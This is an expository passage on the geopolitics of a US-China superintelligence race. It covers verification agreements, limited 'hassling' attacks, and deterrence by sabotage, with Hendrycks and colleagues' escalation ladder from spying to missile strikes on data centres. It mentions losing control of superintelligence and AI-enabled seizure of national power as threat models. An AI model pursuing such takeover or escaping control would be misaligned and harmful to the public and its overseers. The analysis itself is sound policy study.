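Katzke and Futerman propose that both states agree not to build superintelligence and that each check that the other complies. This agreement would prevent the largest shift in power, so verdicts on other matters would have a chance to last. It is not itself a substitute for war, because it would not decide who gets Taiwan or how many chips China may buy.

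The argument rests on the dangers of winning the race. A state that is close to building superintelligence may provoke an attack. If it succeeds, it may lose control of the superintelligence, and if it keeps control, the few people in charge could use the AI to take over their own country. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only for fear that the other was doing so. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating even when it knows that the other is honest.

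Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs to each state:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than one chance in nine that its rival will too. Inspections could miss a great deal and still support the agreement. But the result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were above 10, both states would want to cheat.

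In the same paper, Katzke and Futerman give an example in which an agreement requires much more trust. An American government thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections would change its mind only if they brought the perceived chance of Chinese cheating below 10 per cent. If the government put the total danger of racing, including war, at 50 per cent, it could tolerate almost a 50 per cent chance of cheating. The case for an agreement is therefore strongest among leaders who already think the race is very dangerous, and persuading other leaders of the danger may be harder than designing the inspections.

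Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about voluntary limits. They expect armed forces to want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and think each side would continue in secret. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which a rival could see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. That weakness looks more serious now than when they wrote in December 2024. If methods keep improving about sixfold a year, a project that needs a million chips today would need fewer than 30,000 in two years. Inspectors would have to lower their limits every few months to keep up.

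### Slowing a rival with limited attacks

A state that can't trust its rival's promises may try to slow the rival's rise by force, without starting a full war. The political scientist Peter Schram calls this "hassling". *Hassling* (Schram 2021) examines low-level military operations, which many scholars regard as destabilising. Its main result, as summarised in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen 2021), is that a declining state can remove the reason for a preventive war if its limited attacks slow the shift in power.

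Suppose that A can sabotage B's AI programme and hold B's chance of winning a war at 0.5 instead of letting it reach 0.7. Each side loses 0.03 of the prize to the attacks every year. B can now insist on no more than 0.4, the value of war to it, which leaves up to 0.54 for A after the losses from sabotage. A could get only 0.5 from a preventive war. B also does better than in a preventive war, which would give it 0.3. The attacks waste 0.06 of the prize a year, compared with 0.2 for a war.

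*Hassling* treats limited attacks as a way to change the balance of power. *Hassling as Money Burning* instead treats them as a way to reduce what the winner of a war would gain. Liu and Wen make a similar argument about trade barriers. If a barrier would outlast a war but the two states would remove it in peacetime, the declining state has less reason to fight. In the running example, suppose the barrier would reduce the value of the prize by a sixth after a war. War would then be worth 0.4 to A, no more than B could credibly let A have in peacetime.

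American limits on chip sales could work in both ways, since they slow China's progress and make trade between the two countries less valuable. They also show a drawback of hassling, which is that the target may retaliate. The calculations above assume that B accepts its losses without retaliating.

In the later paper *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram studies a rising state that doesn't know how well its rival can hassle, and so can't tell how fast it can grow without provoking sabotage or war. Schram argues that a rival that gets better at hassling can end up worse off, because the rising state may respond in ways that harm it. A government that feared sabotage of its AI might, for example, hide its data centres or rush to finish before an attack.

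### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage could keep every state from trying to dominate the others with AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made a dash for superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, so no state would try. The authors describe a ladder of increasingly serious responses:

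1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of the model.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre, its cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The plan depends on sabotage being easier than defence. According to the paper, nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. Secret sabotage may also go unnoticed, because training runs often go wrong by themselves.

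This arrangement wouldn't need a treaty or trust between the rivals. It also wouldn't settle any dispute, because each side would only stop the other from changing the balance of power. The paper describes it as a temporary standoff during which states would have good reason to accept inspections. To keep it from becoming a war, the paper recommends that states agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means and place large data centres far from cities. It also recommends that inspectors be able to distinguish a project that threatens other countries from one that runs ordinary chatbots.

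Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence by sabotage will work, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. This figure comes from multiplying the probabilities of three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 per cent). The second is that China will then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 per cent). The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

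The same figures imply a roughly 17 per cent chance that China will attack and the United States will refuse to back down. That wouldn't always lead to war, because the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres. But it is a large risk for a policy meant to prevent war, and small changes in the estimates would make it larger.

The biggest practical weakness is that nobody knows which American action would trigger an attack. An AI programme can grow by a few more chips and a slightly longer training run every month, so no single step is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Delaney notes that vague threats can still deter, and that a state that starts with minor sabotage gives its rival a warning and time to negotiate. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or might have promised to retaliate so firmly that they felt unable to back down.

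Whether sabotage reduces the risk of war depends on what the saboteur would have done without it. If A was certain to start a preventive war, a sabotage campaign with a one-in-five chance of escalating to war would be a great improvement. But A may also use sabotage in many cases where it would otherwise have stayed at peace. Suppose A would have gone to war one time in 20 without the option of sabotage. If it instead uses sabotage half the time, and one campaign in five leads to war, then war happens one time in ten, twice as often as before.

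Delaney points out that a government that wanted the threat of sabotage to work as a deterrent would avoid making its data centres too secure against hackers, so that a frightened rival could use a computer virus instead of a missile. A government that wanted to win the race would secure its data centres tightly and threaten severe retaliation. If the United States chose one policy while China expected it to choose the other, the two could misread each other's actions in a crisis.

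Some of these dangers would be smaller if states used the threat of sabotage to enforce an agreement. If both sides agreed on a limit on training, they would know what counted as a breach, and inspectors could report one before anyone had to guess. The agreement could also restrict the response, for example to disabling the offending data centre. Katzke and Futerman think states that understood the danger of a race would seldom need such a penalty. But a limited response to a proven breach would be much less likely to look like the start of a war than an unexplained attack on a data centre.
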